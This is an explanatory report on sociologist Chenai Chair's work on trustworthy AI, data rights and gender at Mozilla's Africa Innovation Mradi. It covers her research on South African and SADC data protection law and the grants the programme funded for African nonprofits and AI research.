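# Chenai Chair's work on trustworthy AI in Africa at the Mozilla Foundation

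## What was Mozilla's Africa programme, and what was Chair's part in it?

Chenai Chair is a sociologist who works on digital technology, gender and data rights in Africa. From 2019 she held a fellowship and then two jobs at the Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit that owns the company behind the Firefox browser. Both jobs were connected to the Africa Innovation Mradi ("mradi" is Kiswahili for "project"), Mozilla's programme of grants, research, public meetings and product work in Eastern and Southern Africa. During those years, Mozilla campaigned for "trustworthy AI", by which it meant AI that people have some control over and where someone is accountable for the harm it does. Chair has since left Mozilla and now directs the Masakhane African Languages Hub, which funds datasets and language technology for African languages.

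### Chair's route to Mozilla and out of it

Chair came to AI from social science rather than engineering. She studied gender and industrial sociology, then labour studies, at the University of Cape Town, and earned a master's in social science there through a joint degree with universities in Freiburg and Delhi, according to the Masakhane African Languages Hub. For her master's thesis she studied how women in Khayelitsha, one of South Africa's largest townships, used mobile phones. She described the findings in a 2025 TechCabal profile, *For sociologist, Chenai Chair, tech isn’t just tech*. Women advertised their home businesses on Facebook, and younger relatives who were more at ease online ran household enterprises for their elders. When a woman had bought her own phone, a man in the house often decided how she could use it, though a survey of phone ownership would have counted her as connected.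 Chair concluded that norms, culture and trust determine what a device does for its owner, and she has worked from that premise ever since.

Chair then interned at Research ICT Africa, a policy research centre, where she collected data on what mobile phones cost and who used the internet. She later became a researcher and communications manager there. Her next job was gender and digital rights research manager at the World Wide Web Foundation, where she led research on women's rights online, according to Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's biography, *Chenai Chair*.

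Chair then held a Mozilla fellowship, which ran for ten months, from October 2019 to July 2020, according to the call for applicants reposted on the listings site Mladiinfo. She spent it on privacy, data protection, AI and gender, and published the results in November 2020. Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Fellowship Awards News Dec 2020 Jan 2021* describes her as a "former fellow".

Chair was soon back, and in March 2021 she helped run a public discussion of the Mradi at Mozilla's annual festival. That May, the foundation announced her as Special Advisor on Africa in *Mozilla Common Voice Receives $3.4 Million Investment*, which reported funding from the Gates Foundation and the German and British governments for Common Voice, Mozilla's open collection of recorded speech. Part of the money went towards hiring Chair. She was still Special Advisor at the next year's festival, where she appeared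 with colleagues in MozFest's *Africa Mradi Town Hall* (2022). By 24 August 2022 she was Senior Program Officer, the title Abuya (2022) used when quoting her in *Eight Startups Grab Mozilla’s KES 48 Million Kiswahili Voice Technologies Grant*. She held the same position in September 2023, when a reporter met her at a Mozilla festival in Nairobi for The Star's *Mozilla hosts first regional MozFest House in Kenya* (2023).

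Chair most likely left Mozilla between late 2023 and the end of 2024. This estimate counts back from the TechCabal profile, in which she is already running the Hub and describes taking nine months off before returning to work. Her own biography in Creative Commons' *Chenai Chair* lists Mozilla among her previous employers, and AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026) introduces her as head of the Hub. An undated author page on the foundation's website still lists her as a senior program officer, but it is out of date.

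Chair told TechCabal that she left because she was tired of "the song and dance" of persuading funders that African projects had value, and of having to prove she was an expert on her own region. She did not single out Mozilla. TechSpot reported that the foundation shut its advocacy and global programs divisions in October 2024, and J. Bob Alotta, the vice-president for global programmes, belonged to the Mradi team. The closures may have contributed to Chair's departure, but she does not mention layoffs in the TechCabal profile and may well have left before then.

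### What Mozilla means by trustworthy AI

Mozilla borrowed the phrase "trustworthy AI" from the European Union's expert group on AI but gave it its own definition. The Mozilla Foundation's *Trustworthy AI White Paper* (December 2020) defines AI as trustworthy if it is "demonstrably worthy of trust" and if its makers take account of accountability, agency, and the well-being of individuals and groups. "Demonstrably" sets a fairly high bar, because a company's assurance is not enough and someone outside the company has to be able to see that the trust is warranted.

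Mozilla Foundation's *Introduction to the Theory of Change* focuses mainly on agency and accountability. For agency, Mozilla wants designers to build AI with privacy and transparency in mind from the start, so that people keep control over it. Accountability means that companies should answer for systems that discriminate, abuse data or put people in danger. Mozilla wants both because it expects that even good design won't prevent every harm or stop every bad actor.

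Mark Surman, then the foundation's president, gave everyday examples of agency and accountability in an interview with Matsakis (2023), *Mozilla’s Mark Surman on what worries him about AI*. A viewer has agency over YouTube's recommendations if she can tell the system to stop showing her violent videos and it does. There is accountability if whoever deployed a lender's AI has to answer for its biased loan decisions. Surman reasoned that a firm that expects to answer for harm has a reason to think about it before releasing anything.

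The definition had limits that matter for Africa, and Mozilla admitted some of them at the time. The paper covered consumer technology such as social media, search, ride-hailing, wearables, and automated lending and hiring. Mozilla left state surveillance, police facial recognition and autonomous weapons mostly to other organisations, reasoning that better norms in consumer products would carry over into public ones. Many of the paper's examples came from the European Union and the United States, and the foundation asked readers for better ones from elsewhere.

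In his YouTube example, Surman also assumes that people control the phones they use. The women Chair interviewed in Khayelitsha often did not, and a settings menu gives a woman little agency if her husband or brother controls the phone.

In *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI*, a later status update on the 2020 paper, Surman, Bdeir and colleagues kept agency and accountability at the centre but argued that progress on both would be limited without open source development and a market that newcomers can enter. When a handful of companies build closed systems, they reasoned, outside researchers and regulators cannot inspect the systems, and people who dislike the product have no alternative. Speech technology in Africa was a good example. In 2021, when the foundation announced the Common Voice funding, Alexa, Siri and Google Home supported no native African languages, and a few large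 firms held most of the recordings that a competitor would have needed to do better.

### How the Mradi was built

The idea for the programme came from the company side of Mozilla. Alice Munyua, a co-founder of the Kenyan technology policy network KICTANet, joined Mozilla in 2020 and raised its absence from Africa with chief executive Mitchell Baker. An earlier Mozilla mobile product had failed on the continent. The two agreed to go back, "but this time, thoughtfully", as Munyua put it in The Standard's *Mozilla to ride on Kenya as it makes Africa comeback*.

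By September 2020 Munyua was director of the Africa Innovation Program, and Mozilla (2020) announced a series of roundtables with AfriLabs, a network of more than 225 technology hubs in 47 countries. Mozilla wanted to learn what startups and developers needed and to gather product ideas. The announcement did not mention social justice, which later became prominent in the programme.

Six months later the strategy was still undecided. Chair and two foundation colleagues, Roselyn Odoyo and Hanan Elmasu, used Mozilla Festival's *Africa Innovation Mradi Community Discussion* (2021) to ask the public what innovation for a healthy internet in Africa would look like, what sort of movement could support it, and what Mozilla's role in that movement should be. They presented the Mradi as a joint commitment by the Mozilla Foundation and the Mozilla Corporation, which makes Firefox, to combine product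 development, policy work and community building.

The corporation handled products and support for innovators. It launched Pocket, an app for saving articles to read offline, in Kenya. It also ran a contest with the Nairobi county government to find entrepreneurs and students who could benefit from an acceleration programme (Benamara, 2023, *Mozilla Africa Mradi Innovation Challenge Empowers Tech Entrepreneurs in Nairobi*). The foundation handled what it calls movement building, through grants to nonprofits and artists, fellowships, festivals, a scheme to bring ethics into computer science teaching in Kenya, and the collection of voice data with local communities.

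Both parts of the programme involved policy. Munyua had spent six years on the board of Kenya's communications regulator and two as vice-chair of the committee through which governments advise ICANN, the body that oversees internet domain names, according to Africa IGF's *Alice Munyua* (2022). The foundation planned to host senior technology policy fellows and expand its advocacy. Policy and innovation also overlapped. In October 2021, Mozilla introduced an initiative called Powering Local Innovation in the Global South (Mozilla, 2021). Its funder, the Omidyar Network, intended the money to help civil society groups and independent journalists press for stronger regulation of the digital economy.

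Accounts differ on who owned the Mradi. The Standard's reporter, after interviewing Munyua, called it the corporation's signature initiative, led by Munyua and based in Kenya. The Mozilla Foundation (2022), in a review of the year, called it "pan-Mozilla" and wrote mostly about the foundation's own grants and datasets. The joint description from 2021 fits the evidence best. The programme had two halves with separate staff, so a phrase like "head of the Mradi" needs some care.

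Despite its name, Mozilla's Africa programme concentrated on a few countries in Eastern and Southern Africa. Munyua treated Kenya as the testing ground for products. The foundation's In Real Life Fund, a grant scheme for African nonprofits, gave priority to Kenya and South Africa. The voice work centred on Kiswahili, with grants for projects in Kenya, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

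Staff in both halves described their method similarly. Munyua said that Mozilla did not claim to know what Kenyans needed, and wanted Kenyan organisations to tell it. The foundation said "We build with and not for" and called its approach non-extractive, meaning that it would work through local partners instead of arriving with finished plans. These statements of intent come from the people running the programme, so they are weak evidence about how it went.

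The Mradi was also not formally an AI programme. The 2021 session description is about innovation and a healthy internet and does not mention AI. AI came in through particular projects, above all Common Voice, whose recordings train speech recognition systems, and through awards for artists who explain AI to the public. Chair had come from a fellowship on AI and data protection and worked on Common Voice from the start, so she was closer to the AI work than most of her colleagues.

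### What Chair did and what colleagues did

Chair coordinated the Mradi and led Common Voice's work on African languages, with a focus on East Africa, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Chenai Chair*. In Mozilla's *Announcing Partnership to Grow Kiswahili Data Set*, the Common Voice team told volunteers to contact her with questions about Kiswahili. Mozilla hired Kathleen Siminyu as machine learning fellow and Rebecca Ryakitimbo Mwimbi and Britone Mwasaru as community fellows in the same round, so the language work was a group effort from the beginning.

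More recent biographies, including the Hub's, have Chair leading the Mradi as well. "Coordinated" is probably the more accurate verb, and it applies to the foundation's half. Munyua held the title of director at the corporation, and by late 2022 that of senior director, as ITU's *Ms. Alice Munyua* records. Inside the foundation, other people ran whole areas of the programme:

- **Roselyn Odoyo** oversaw the strategy and running of the grantmaking arm, according to Civic Tech Africa's *Roselyn Odoyo*. She spoke for the In Real Life Fund at its launch in November 2022 and later wrote the foundation's published reflections on the Mradi's grantmaking.
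- **Koliwe Majama** led the Mradi's research and supported senior fellows working on trustworthy AI and technology policy, as her speaker's biography for MWC Barcelona has it.

The foundation's team had nine members at the end of 2022. Some of them, such as Elmasu, who directed fellowships and awards, had duties well beyond Africa.

Nothing that the Mradi funded or convened is Chair's alone. In August 2022, eight Kiswahili voice projects received $50,000 each. Chair welcomed the winners in the press, but a committee of Mozilla staff and an outside consultant, Charlene Migwe-Kagume, had picked them. In Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla’s Africa Innovation Mradi Introduces Its In Real Life Fund* (2022), Odoyo credited the fund to the whole team after "months of imagining and shaping" it. Volunteers made the Kiswahili recordings in Common Voice, so Chair can fairly take credit for leading the African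 languages programme but not for making the dataset.

The argument is Chair's own. She made it in interviews and public statements, and above all in *My Data Rights*, her November 2020 report on privacy, AI and gender. The Mozilla Foundation attributes that report to her fellowship, which ended before she started either of her jobs on the Mradi.

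## What did Chair's research find about AI, privacy and gender in Southern Africa?

Chair began her fellowship by criticizing how South Africa's government approached AI. The government saw AI as part of a "Fourth Industrial Revolution" that would bring growth and jobs. It had set up a commission on the subject in 2019 and planned to teach coding and robotics to children from the age of six. *Reframing South Africa's Fourth Industrial Revolution (4thIR) conversation for data rights*, an essay Chair wrote for Mozilla, argued that these plans ignored the country's already high inequality. She wrote that women might be the last to benefit and that "not all are equal in the eyes of AI". South Africans had campaigned for years for cheaper mobile data under the slogan #DataMustFall. After a breach at a major bank affected 1.7 million accounts, Chair wanted similar public pressure over what companies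 and the state did with personal data.

Chair developed her fellowship report, *My Data Rights*, into a book chapter, *Gendered digital inequalities*. The chapter examines South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act of 2013 (POPIA) and the SADC Model Law. POPIA took full effect in July 2020, with a year's grace for compliance. The Model Law is a non-binding template for data protection law that ministers from the Southern African Development Community, a bloc of 16 states, adopted in 2012. Chair concluded that both texts protect personal data in general terms but largely overlook the particular ways that privacy breaches and automated decisions hurt women and gender-diverse people, though her evidence of gaps in the law was stronger than her evidence of the harm itself.

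### The framework

Chair found no single theory that covered all this, so she combined four. One was data feminism, from a 2020 book by Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein. It starts with power: who collects data, who is represented in it, and who benefits. Lived experience counts as evidence, and binary categories such as male and female are open to question. Chair used data feminism to design the research, which helps explain why she consulted activists as well as lawyers and engineers.

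Chair used the feminist principles of the internet, which activists first drafted at a meeting in Malaysia in 2014, as her standard. Under these principles, people should have full control over their own data, and platforms should build consent into their design and terms of service. A company can comply with data protection law and still fall short of this standard if its users had no real choice.

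Intersectionality, a concept from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, holds that sexism affects people differently depending on their race, class, sexuality and where they live. Averages can therefore mislead when people assess AI. A lender using it could approve men and women at the same overall rate and still turn away most Black women in rural areas. Chair also used the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins's account of where power operates, which covers personal relationships and social norms as well as the law. It includes, for example, the power of the men who decided how women in Khayelitsha used their phones.

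Data justice means judging a data system by its effects on people who are already disadvantaged, so the analysis begins with social conditions instead of software. In South Africa, for instance, women earned around 70 percent as much as men per month. A credit model trained on those earnings could score women lower even if its code had no mistakes.

This framework told Chair where to look for harm. It could not tell her how often harm occurs, and for that she needed evidence.

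### What the activists feared

Chair interviewed ten people from technical, academic and legal backgrounds who had worked on gender, privacy and data protection. She also surveyed 25 people involved in gender and sexual justice, including researchers, media workers, grantmakers and a bookseller. She found them by snowball sampling, in which early participants lead the researcher to others. Participants could withdraw at any stage, and she sent them a draft to review.

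Chair had little African evidence to start from. Most of the documented harms she found came from Europe and the United States: fake pornographic videos of women, advertisements that steered better-paid jobs towards men, and image software that labelled Black people as gorillas. She turned some of these into scenarios and asked the 25 activists how they would unfold in South Africa.

| Scenario | Responses |
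|---|---|
| Collection and processing of personal data | 24 worried about who had access, 22 about how the data would be used, 21 about where it was stored |
| Online monitoring and targeted advertising | All knew of it |
| Discrimination by algorithms, such as a hiring tool biased against women | Half knew of it; 18 were concerned; 22 thought it important for South Africa |
| Security cameras and facial recognition | 20 feared for their privacy; 16 saw a use against crime |
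| Breaches that expose someone's sexual orientation or location | All knew of it; 24 were concerned and wanted to know how to respond |

The written answers are more informative than the totals. One respondent relied on social media to reach clients seeking abortions, so a leak could expose those clients to stigma. Activists noticed that advertisements followed their location and worried that opponents could find them the same way. Women searching for abortion services reportedly seemed to be directed to illegal providers. Five respondents raised racial and gender discrimination in financial services, and one expected lenders to exclude people from townships, rural areas and informal settlements. Others thought cameras in wealthy areas would mark Black people as outsiders and therefore suspects.

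Chair's findings don't show how common the harms are. She recruited people whose jobs made them alert to abuse of data, and snowball sampling tends to reach people who know each other and think alike. The scenarios measured what respondents expected to happen, and Chair did not test whether, for example, search engines really favoured illegal clinics. She also reports that 73 percent of participants considered cameras a relevant issue, but no whole number of people out of 25 gives that figure, so some probably skipped the question.

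A small, deliberately chosen group can still identify risks that an outsider would miss, as the abortion example shows. All the respondents knew about profiling and exposure, but only half knew about biased algorithms, the danger most specific to AI, which suggests that profiling and exposure felt more real to them. The survey supports Chair's case on privacy better than her case on automated discrimination. Later research has begun to supply the local evidence she lacked. *Beneficial Visibility*, a qualitative case study that cites her report, examines South African women's experience of digitised social protection.

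### What the law leaves out

Section 15(4) of the SADC Model Law alarmed Chair more than any other clause. The Model Law treats data about a person's sex life as sensitive and generally requires written consent before anyone processes it. Section 15(4) makes an exception for organisations whose main purpose is to evaluate, guide and treat "persons whose sexual conduct can be qualified as an offence", as long as a public body has recognised and subsidised them for that purpose.

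That wording would suit a treatment programme for rapists, but it also covers any other sexual conduct that a country has made a crime. In *Shaping the Future of Multilateralism*, a paper for the Heinrich Böll foundation, Chair (2021) listed Namibia, Eswatini, Malawi, Tanzania and Zimbabwe as countries in the region that criminalised certain sex acts to suppress particular groups. In such a country, a state-backed body that offered to "treat" gay people could keep records on them without their consent. The clause could also expose sex workers and, in countries with broad obscenity laws, might even apply to people whose intimate pictures someone else had leaked.

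In one passage of the chapter, Chair says the clause covers behaviour "deemed harmful to society" and objects that the template never defines harm. The text she quotes elsewhere refers to offences, which is narrower and makes the danger depend on each country's criminal law.

The clause also has no force until a national parliament adopts it, and neither the chapter nor the 2021 paper names a country that has done so. The risk is still worth taking seriously because, according to the media freedom group MISA, the template has informed most data protection laws in the region, and at least 12 SADC countries had such a law by 2023. Someone still needs to check each of these laws for the clause. Chair had found no earlier criticism of it from digital rights or queer groups, so drawing attention to it was a real contribution.

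Chair objects that the "he or she" wording in South Africa's *Protection of Personal Information Act* (POPIA, 2013) discriminates against people who identify as neither. The act in fact refers in places to "him, her or it", because it protects companies as well as people, but its drafters neglected to include a pronoun for non-binary people. Chair contrasts this with South Africa's cybercrimes bill, which a parliamentary committee agreed in 2020 to redraft in non-binary language. POPIA's pronouns probably have little practical effect, since the act covers any identifiable living person.

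The act's omission of gender from section 26 may matter more. In the copy hosted by ICT Policy Africa, that section restricts the processing of data about race, health, sex life and biometrics, among other things, but a business can handle data about a customer's gender under the act's ordinary rules. The SADC Model Law, despite its faults, classes gender as sensitive.

### Does existing law already cover these harms?

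Under Section 71 of POPIA, with some exceptions, nobody may be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing intended to profile them if it has legal consequences for them or affects them substantially. The profile might cover their work performance, creditworthiness, health or location. Chair calls the rule important for tackling bias in financial services. The Mozilla Foundation was more critical in its summary of *My Data Rights*, calling the act unsuited to problems involving both AI and gender.

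Chair's more generous reading is sound in some cases. If a bank's software refuses a woman a loan and no employee reviews the refusal, section 71 plainly applies unless an exception does. Hiring is harder because of the word "solely", since an employer can have software rank the applicants and then ask a manager to approve the shortlist. Advertising is even harder, because a woman who never sees an advertisement for a well-paid job has no refusal to challenge and may never learn that the job existed.

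Chair also points out that AI developers often work with aggregated data that no longer identifies anyone. Patterns in that data can still reveal gender or sexuality, or disadvantage a whole community. A law designed to protect identifiable individuals is poorly suited to preventing these harms. POPIA has this limitation partly because of its age. Leipsig notes in *Regulating automated decision-making* that it took seven years to develop and was enacted in 2013, well before the current generation of AI.

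Equality law fills part of the gap. South Africa's constitution forbids discrimination on the basis of sex or gender, which Chair acknowledges in a single line of the chapter. In principle, the ban applies whether a person or a program discriminates. Chair does not explore how far a claimant could get with this argument, which is a weakness in a study of whether the law protects women from biased AI. She would probably reply that the claimant first has to find out what happened. Unlike the lender, someone refused a loan cannot compare that refusal with thousands of others.

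The gap is therefore narrower than Mozilla's summary suggests. South African law already formally covers several of these harms, but people have few ways to discover that the harms have occurred. This strengthens Chair's argument for impact assessments and transparency reports, and weakens the argument for new prohibitions.

### Consent when people cannot refuse

POPIA defines consent as a voluntary, specific and informed expression of will, and the SADC Model Law adds that it must be unequivocal. Chair thinks both definitions assume a person can say no. She gives the example of social grants, where an applicant who needs the money has to hand over whatever data the office asks for, whether or not the form has a box for consent. She cites the case of Sassa, South Africa's grants agency, and the company Cash Paymaster Services, in which recipients' data was used without authorisation.

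The law's definitions can fairly be read as excluding consent given under such pressure, since it isn't voluntary. But that reading gives the applicant no more control, because she still needs the grant. Chair wants the law to treat consent as a continuing process between parties with equal power. A statute probably can't create equal power between a government and a person who depends on it for food. Limits on what the office may collect and reuse look more practical, since they protect even people who agreed to everything. Both laws already contain such limits, but they still have to be enforced.

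Chair returned to consent in *Where My Data At?* (Chair and Mhaka, 2022), a study with Zimbabwean lawyer and activist Tinatswe Mhaka of how African feminists might resist data collection. Chair was by then a senior program officer at Mozilla, but a programme of Internews, a media development organisation, funded the study. The researchers surveyed 64 people in 14 countries, most of them women and over half aged 25 to 34. Seventy percent saw control over their information as a significant aspect of privacy. One participant called using online services "consent by force", since opting out was not really possible.

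Ten feminists from Malawi, South Africa, Zambia and Zimbabwe then took part in two weeks of exercises. They kept diaries of a day online, searched for traces of themselves, and discussed the results over WhatsApp and Zoom. Some found their names in articles they had never agreed to appear in. One had seen a chat group circulate a picture of an LGBTQIA person to stir up hatred, and decided it was safer to censor herself. Some participants felt more in control when they used services with stronger privacy settings, such as Mozilla's own Firefox.

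Chair and Mhaka planned to compare four countries, with four participants from each. Too many dropped out, so the study describes individual experiences and cannot show how Malawi differs from South Africa. Its participants, like those in the 2020 survey, were already politically engaged. Even among them, fewer people knew about the more technical harms. While 86 percent knew that abusers use personal data to attack women online, only 56 percent knew of discrimination in access to services such as health care.

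The researchers also read the privacy policy of Zambia's national broadcaster. It gives European residents the right to see, correct and delete their data, but does not make clear whether Zambians have the same right.

### Rules made in Europe

The broadcaster's policy illustrates the argument of Chair's 2021 paper that European influence has led African lawmakers to pay more attention to alignment with Europe than to local needs. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applied in full from 2018, affects anyone who wants to keep trading with the bloc. Europe is Africa's largest trading partner, so African governments had a strong reason to match the regulation. Before the GDPR took effect, the European Commission and the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, had funded the project behind the SADC Model Law, and early drafts of the GDPR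 had shaped the model law's contents.

Chair compared the GDPR with the SADC template. The GDPR gives special protection to data on sex life and sexual orientation but not to data on gender. The SADC template also protects data on gender, although it recognises only men and women. Chair thinks the difference matters because ordinary data can carry a gendered risk. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, men stalked women who had left their contact details for infection tracing. The SADC template is better on this point, and a government that simply copied the GDPR would lose the protection for gender data. Neither text defines gender, sexual orientation or sexual life.

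Africa also has a regional treaty, the African Union Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, known as the Malabo Convention. When Chair did her fellowship research, only eight countries had ratified it and it was not yet binding. It entered into force on 8 June 2023, according to Chatham House's *The AU took important action on cybersecurity at its 2024 summit* (2024). The African Union's status list (2024) shows that 16 of its 55 member states had ratified it, including only five of the 16 SADC countries: Angola, Mauritius, Mozambique, Namibia and Zambia. South Africa had signed it in February 2023 but had not ratified it.

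The total was still 16 in October 2025, according to Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025), which attributes this to the treaty's combination of electronic transactions, data protection and cybersecurity. Most African countries handle these in separate laws. The campaign group Youth Democracy Cohort puts the total at 20 for 2026, but the African Union's list dates from 2024 and is too old to confirm this. On either count, most African countries remain outside the treaty.

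### What Chair recommended

Chair asked lawmakers to define the harms that intersex, transgender and gender-diverse people face, and to treat online abuse as being on the same continuum as offline violence. She wanted organisations to consider gender when they assess the impact of a data project, and to explain automated decisions, especially financial ones. She held that whoever collects the data should be responsible for making its use understandable. In the 2021 paper she added that data protection authorities should work with gender-justice activists to monitor complaints. She also proposed using the Yogyakarta Principles, a 2006 statement by human rights experts on sexual orientation and gender identity, as a starting point for better law.

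Chair advised civil society to document local harms with universities, advise legislators, and run awareness campaigns for marginalised groups. The Mozilla Foundation's summary also lists strategic litigation (court cases chosen to set a precedent) and registers of where AI is used and what effects it has. Chair advised developers to build in privacy from the start, tell the public how their systems work, and involve affected groups in writing ethical guidelines. Much of this advice concerns agency and accountability, which are part of Mozilla's definition of trustworthy AI. Chair and Mhaka later called for an African feminist data manifesto and a network of feminists working on data.

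Documentation should arguably come first, because Chair's research showed how little evidence there was from Africa. But she also gave activist groups a lot of work, and recognised that they would need state or donor funding and enough independence to resist pressure from the technology sector.

South Africa has not yet settled the AI policy that these proposals might influence. The government published its *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) for comment on 10 April 2026. Sixteen days later the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, announced its withdrawal because the reference list contained fictitious sources, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June so that officials could rework the policy and set national standards for the ethical use of AI, according to SAnews' *Cabinet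 approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies cancelled the entire draft in a gazette notice of 12 June, *Withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026).

Van Rooyen (2026) reported in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* that the new version of the policy is due before cabinet by March 2027, and that the public can comment only after that. In late November, the officials redrafting the policy told members of parliament that they had no mandate to brief them, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026). The parliamentary committee was meanwhile considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act.

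## What did the programme fund, and what came of it?

Chair had advised civil society groups to work with universities on documenting how data systems harm people in Africa. The Mradi later paid for research of this kind, but it was the smallest of the programme's three main funding streams, with grants of just over $60,000 in total. The In Real Life (IRL) Fund had $350,000 for nonprofits, and the voice data work in East Africa had $3.4 million from outside donors.

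### The In Real Life Fund

Mozilla opened the IRL Fund in November 2022. The rules, set out in Mozilla's *Africa Innovation Mradi*, offered three sizes of grant for up to a year's work:

- **$50,000** for groups of organisations working together in Kenya or South Africa, or for pan-African networks active in both. The lead applicant needed at least three years of operation.
- **$25,000** for organisations or partnerships working in Kenya and South Africa, with at least two years of operation.
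- **$15,000** for organisations anywhere on the continent. A group that had not registered legally could apply through one that had.

Reviewers scored each proposal and then met to discuss it. They considered whether it was feasible and would last, what it would do for the people it served, and whether it took account of overlapping kinds of disadvantage. Mozilla had promised a committee of "external experts", but the panel of seven that it thanked included three of its own people: Chair, the machine learning fellow Kathleen Siminyu, and Rotimi Babalola, an engineer on Common Voice. The other four included a human rights lawyer and an official at a private philanthropy. Chair therefore had a direct say in who received IRL money, unlike in the Kiswahili awards.

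Mozilla lists twelve grantees, with four each in Kenya and South Africa and one each in Mozambique, Rwanda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Open Cities Lab, in South Africa, had a website showing voters who is standing in their area, and planned a version that groups in other countries could adapt for their own elections. SameSame, also in South Africa, was turning a form of cognitive behavioural therapy into a WhatsApp chatbot for young LGBTQI+ people with depression or anxiety. In Kenya, The Institute for Social Accountability wanted to replace a text-message service with an app that would let citizens follow and question public budgets. A Mozambican association was expanding Juris, an app that explains the country's law in words and pictures.

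Only one of the twelve descriptions mentions AI. Electric South, which trains artists in virtual and augmented reality, planned workshops on what AI means for artists, how it works in informal economies, and how deepfakes affect documentary film. The rest of the cohort worked mainly on digital skills, online safety, access to information and activism.

That is a small share for a foundation whose main cause was trustworthy AI, but it fits Chair's 2020 finding that activists knew far more about surveillance and exposure than about biased algorithms. The groups that applied may have had similar priorities. But the panel's preferences also shaped the list, so the twelve projects are only a rough guide to what African nonprofits wanted.

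Mozilla said it had kept the call broad to avoid imposing a single story on the continent. The resulting applications included urban and rural projects and work on gender, education and access. Mozilla admitted that some projects "weren't the right fit", but said they had shown where groups lacked resources.

It called the exclusion of for-profit applicants a gap worth exploring. A company could still join a $25,000 project if a nonprofit applied. Mozilla Corporation also ran its own contest for start-ups and students in Nairobi. Kirwa (2023) reported in *6 Kenyan innovators bag Sh13m through Africa Mradi challenge* that it gave 13 million shillings (roughly $90,000) to six winners. But a small social enterprise outside Nairobi would have struggled to get into either scheme.

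The IRL grants ran for twelve months from March 2023, and grantees compared experiences on quarterly calls, according to the award details in Mozilla's *Africa Innovation Mradi*. By spring 2024, the Kenyan institute had its new app, and the SIVIO Institute in Zimbabwe had a tool for measuring whether financial inclusion policies reach small businesses. Both appear in a Mozilla writer's interviews with grantees on Mozilla's *Fellowships & Awards Blog*. The interviews are good evidence that the products exist, but weaker evidence that they helped anyone. Mozilla counted eight grantees in its review of 2023, but the list of twelve is more likely to be right because it names and describes each one.

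### Seven studies of AI

The research grants dealt with AI directly. In July 2023, Mozilla offered $5,000 to $10,000 to people studying how AI affected communities they already worked with in Eastern and Southern Africa (Mozilla, 2023). Applicants did not have to be technology experts. Mozilla wanted to know how a community understood AI, whether AI was shifting power or meeting people's needs, and what chances people had to raise problems with developers or regulators.

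In January 2024, Mozilla announced seven winners, chosen by its staff, fellows and past grantees (Mozilla, 2024). Most of the projects were about women's rights or gender.

| Grantee | Country | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Duduetsang Mokoele | South Africa | Automated decisions about social grants |
| Tshwaranang Legal Advocacy Centre | South Africa | Women's access to AI and its effect on gender-based violence in the Eastern Cape |
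| Creatives Garage | Kenya | AI and creative workers |
| Cherie Oyier | Kenya | Worldcoin's collection of iris scans |
| HER Internet | Uganda | Social media algorithms and LGBTQ organising |
| Min'enhle Ncube | Zambia | AI in maternal health care |
| Kabulonga Multi-purpose Disability Cooperative | Zambia | AI and jobs for disabled people in Zambia and Zimbabwe |

**Maternal care in Zambia.** Ncube, an anthropologist, studied DawaMom, an app from the Lusaka start-up Dawa Health. The company's clinicians visit pregnant women at home and record their blood pressure, haemoglobin, symptoms and medical history. Software uses these records to estimate who is at risk of disorders such as preeclampsia, a dangerous condition marked by high blood pressure. The app also sends each woman personalised advice. Ncube's *Challenges of AI in Maternal Healthcare* cites a government assessment that attributes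 about 18 percent of Zambia's maternal deaths to preeclampsia and the seizures it can cause.

Ncube asked whose bodies and habits the data represented. She examined archives and record-keeping, past and present, in Zambia, South Africa and Zimbabwe, analysed how DawaMom gathers its data, and interviewed health workers and mothers, some of whom used the app. According to Mozilla's *Addressing AI Bias in Maternal Healthcare in Southern Africa* (2024), she found that Dawa Health had too few local records and supplemented them with free datasets that had little connection to Zambian patients, taken from Kaggle, an online data-sharing platform. Many rural women struggled to use the app because they lacked a suitable phone or a reliable connection, or could not read well.

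Ncube found that some of the women took traditional herbal remedies during pregnancy, and she thinks these may produce abnormal readings. The app has no way to record the remedies, so it groups those readings with ones that have other causes. She recommends that developers work with traditional healers and include traditional remedies in the data.

Recording what a patient has taken is good medical practice and would help a clinician interpret a high reading. Deciding whether the app should recommend any of the remedies would require clinical evidence. Ncube's qualitative study identifies ways the app could go wrong, but it does not measure how often the app misjudges a pregnancy or whether it does worse than a clinic without it.

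**Social media in Uganda.** HER Internet, a feminist digital rights group in Kampala, studied how the algorithms that rank posts affect LGBTQ people in a country that criminalises them. According to Mozilla's *Research* (2024), the group held interviews and focus groups with 65 people from four districts and analysed Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Twitter. Participants said recommendations helped them find friends, support and campaigns, especially where they could not safely meet in person. They also described harassment, extortion and outing, and feared that the algorithms spread falsehoods about them.

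The participants could report what they saw online, but neither they nor the researchers could tell why a platform had shown it. A hateful post may spread because an algorithm promotes it, because many people share it, or both. Without the platforms' data, the study provides stronger evidence of harassment than of algorithms' role in it. HER Internet asked the platforms to open their data to researchers.

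**Artists in Kenya.** The arts organisation Creatives Garage reached 130 people through a survey, two focus groups and 15 interviews, according to its *AIKE Report 2024* (2024). Most already used AI in their work. Mozilla's *Creatives in Kenya Embrace AI But Wary of Its Bias* (2024) reported that they named 55 tools, none of them from Kenya. Participants worried most about losing work and about copyright, and they complained that the tools' output showed little knowledge of Africa. Most participants came from Nairobi, so the high rate of use probably does not hold for artists elsewhere in the country.

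Mokoele turned her research into a short documentary, *Mind the People*, about applicants for South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, then worth 350 rand a month. She argues in Mozilla's *In South Africa, an Algorithm Stands in the Way of Social Security* (2024) that the state's software rejects people who qualify and that they have almost no way to find out why or to appeal. The online system worked only in English.

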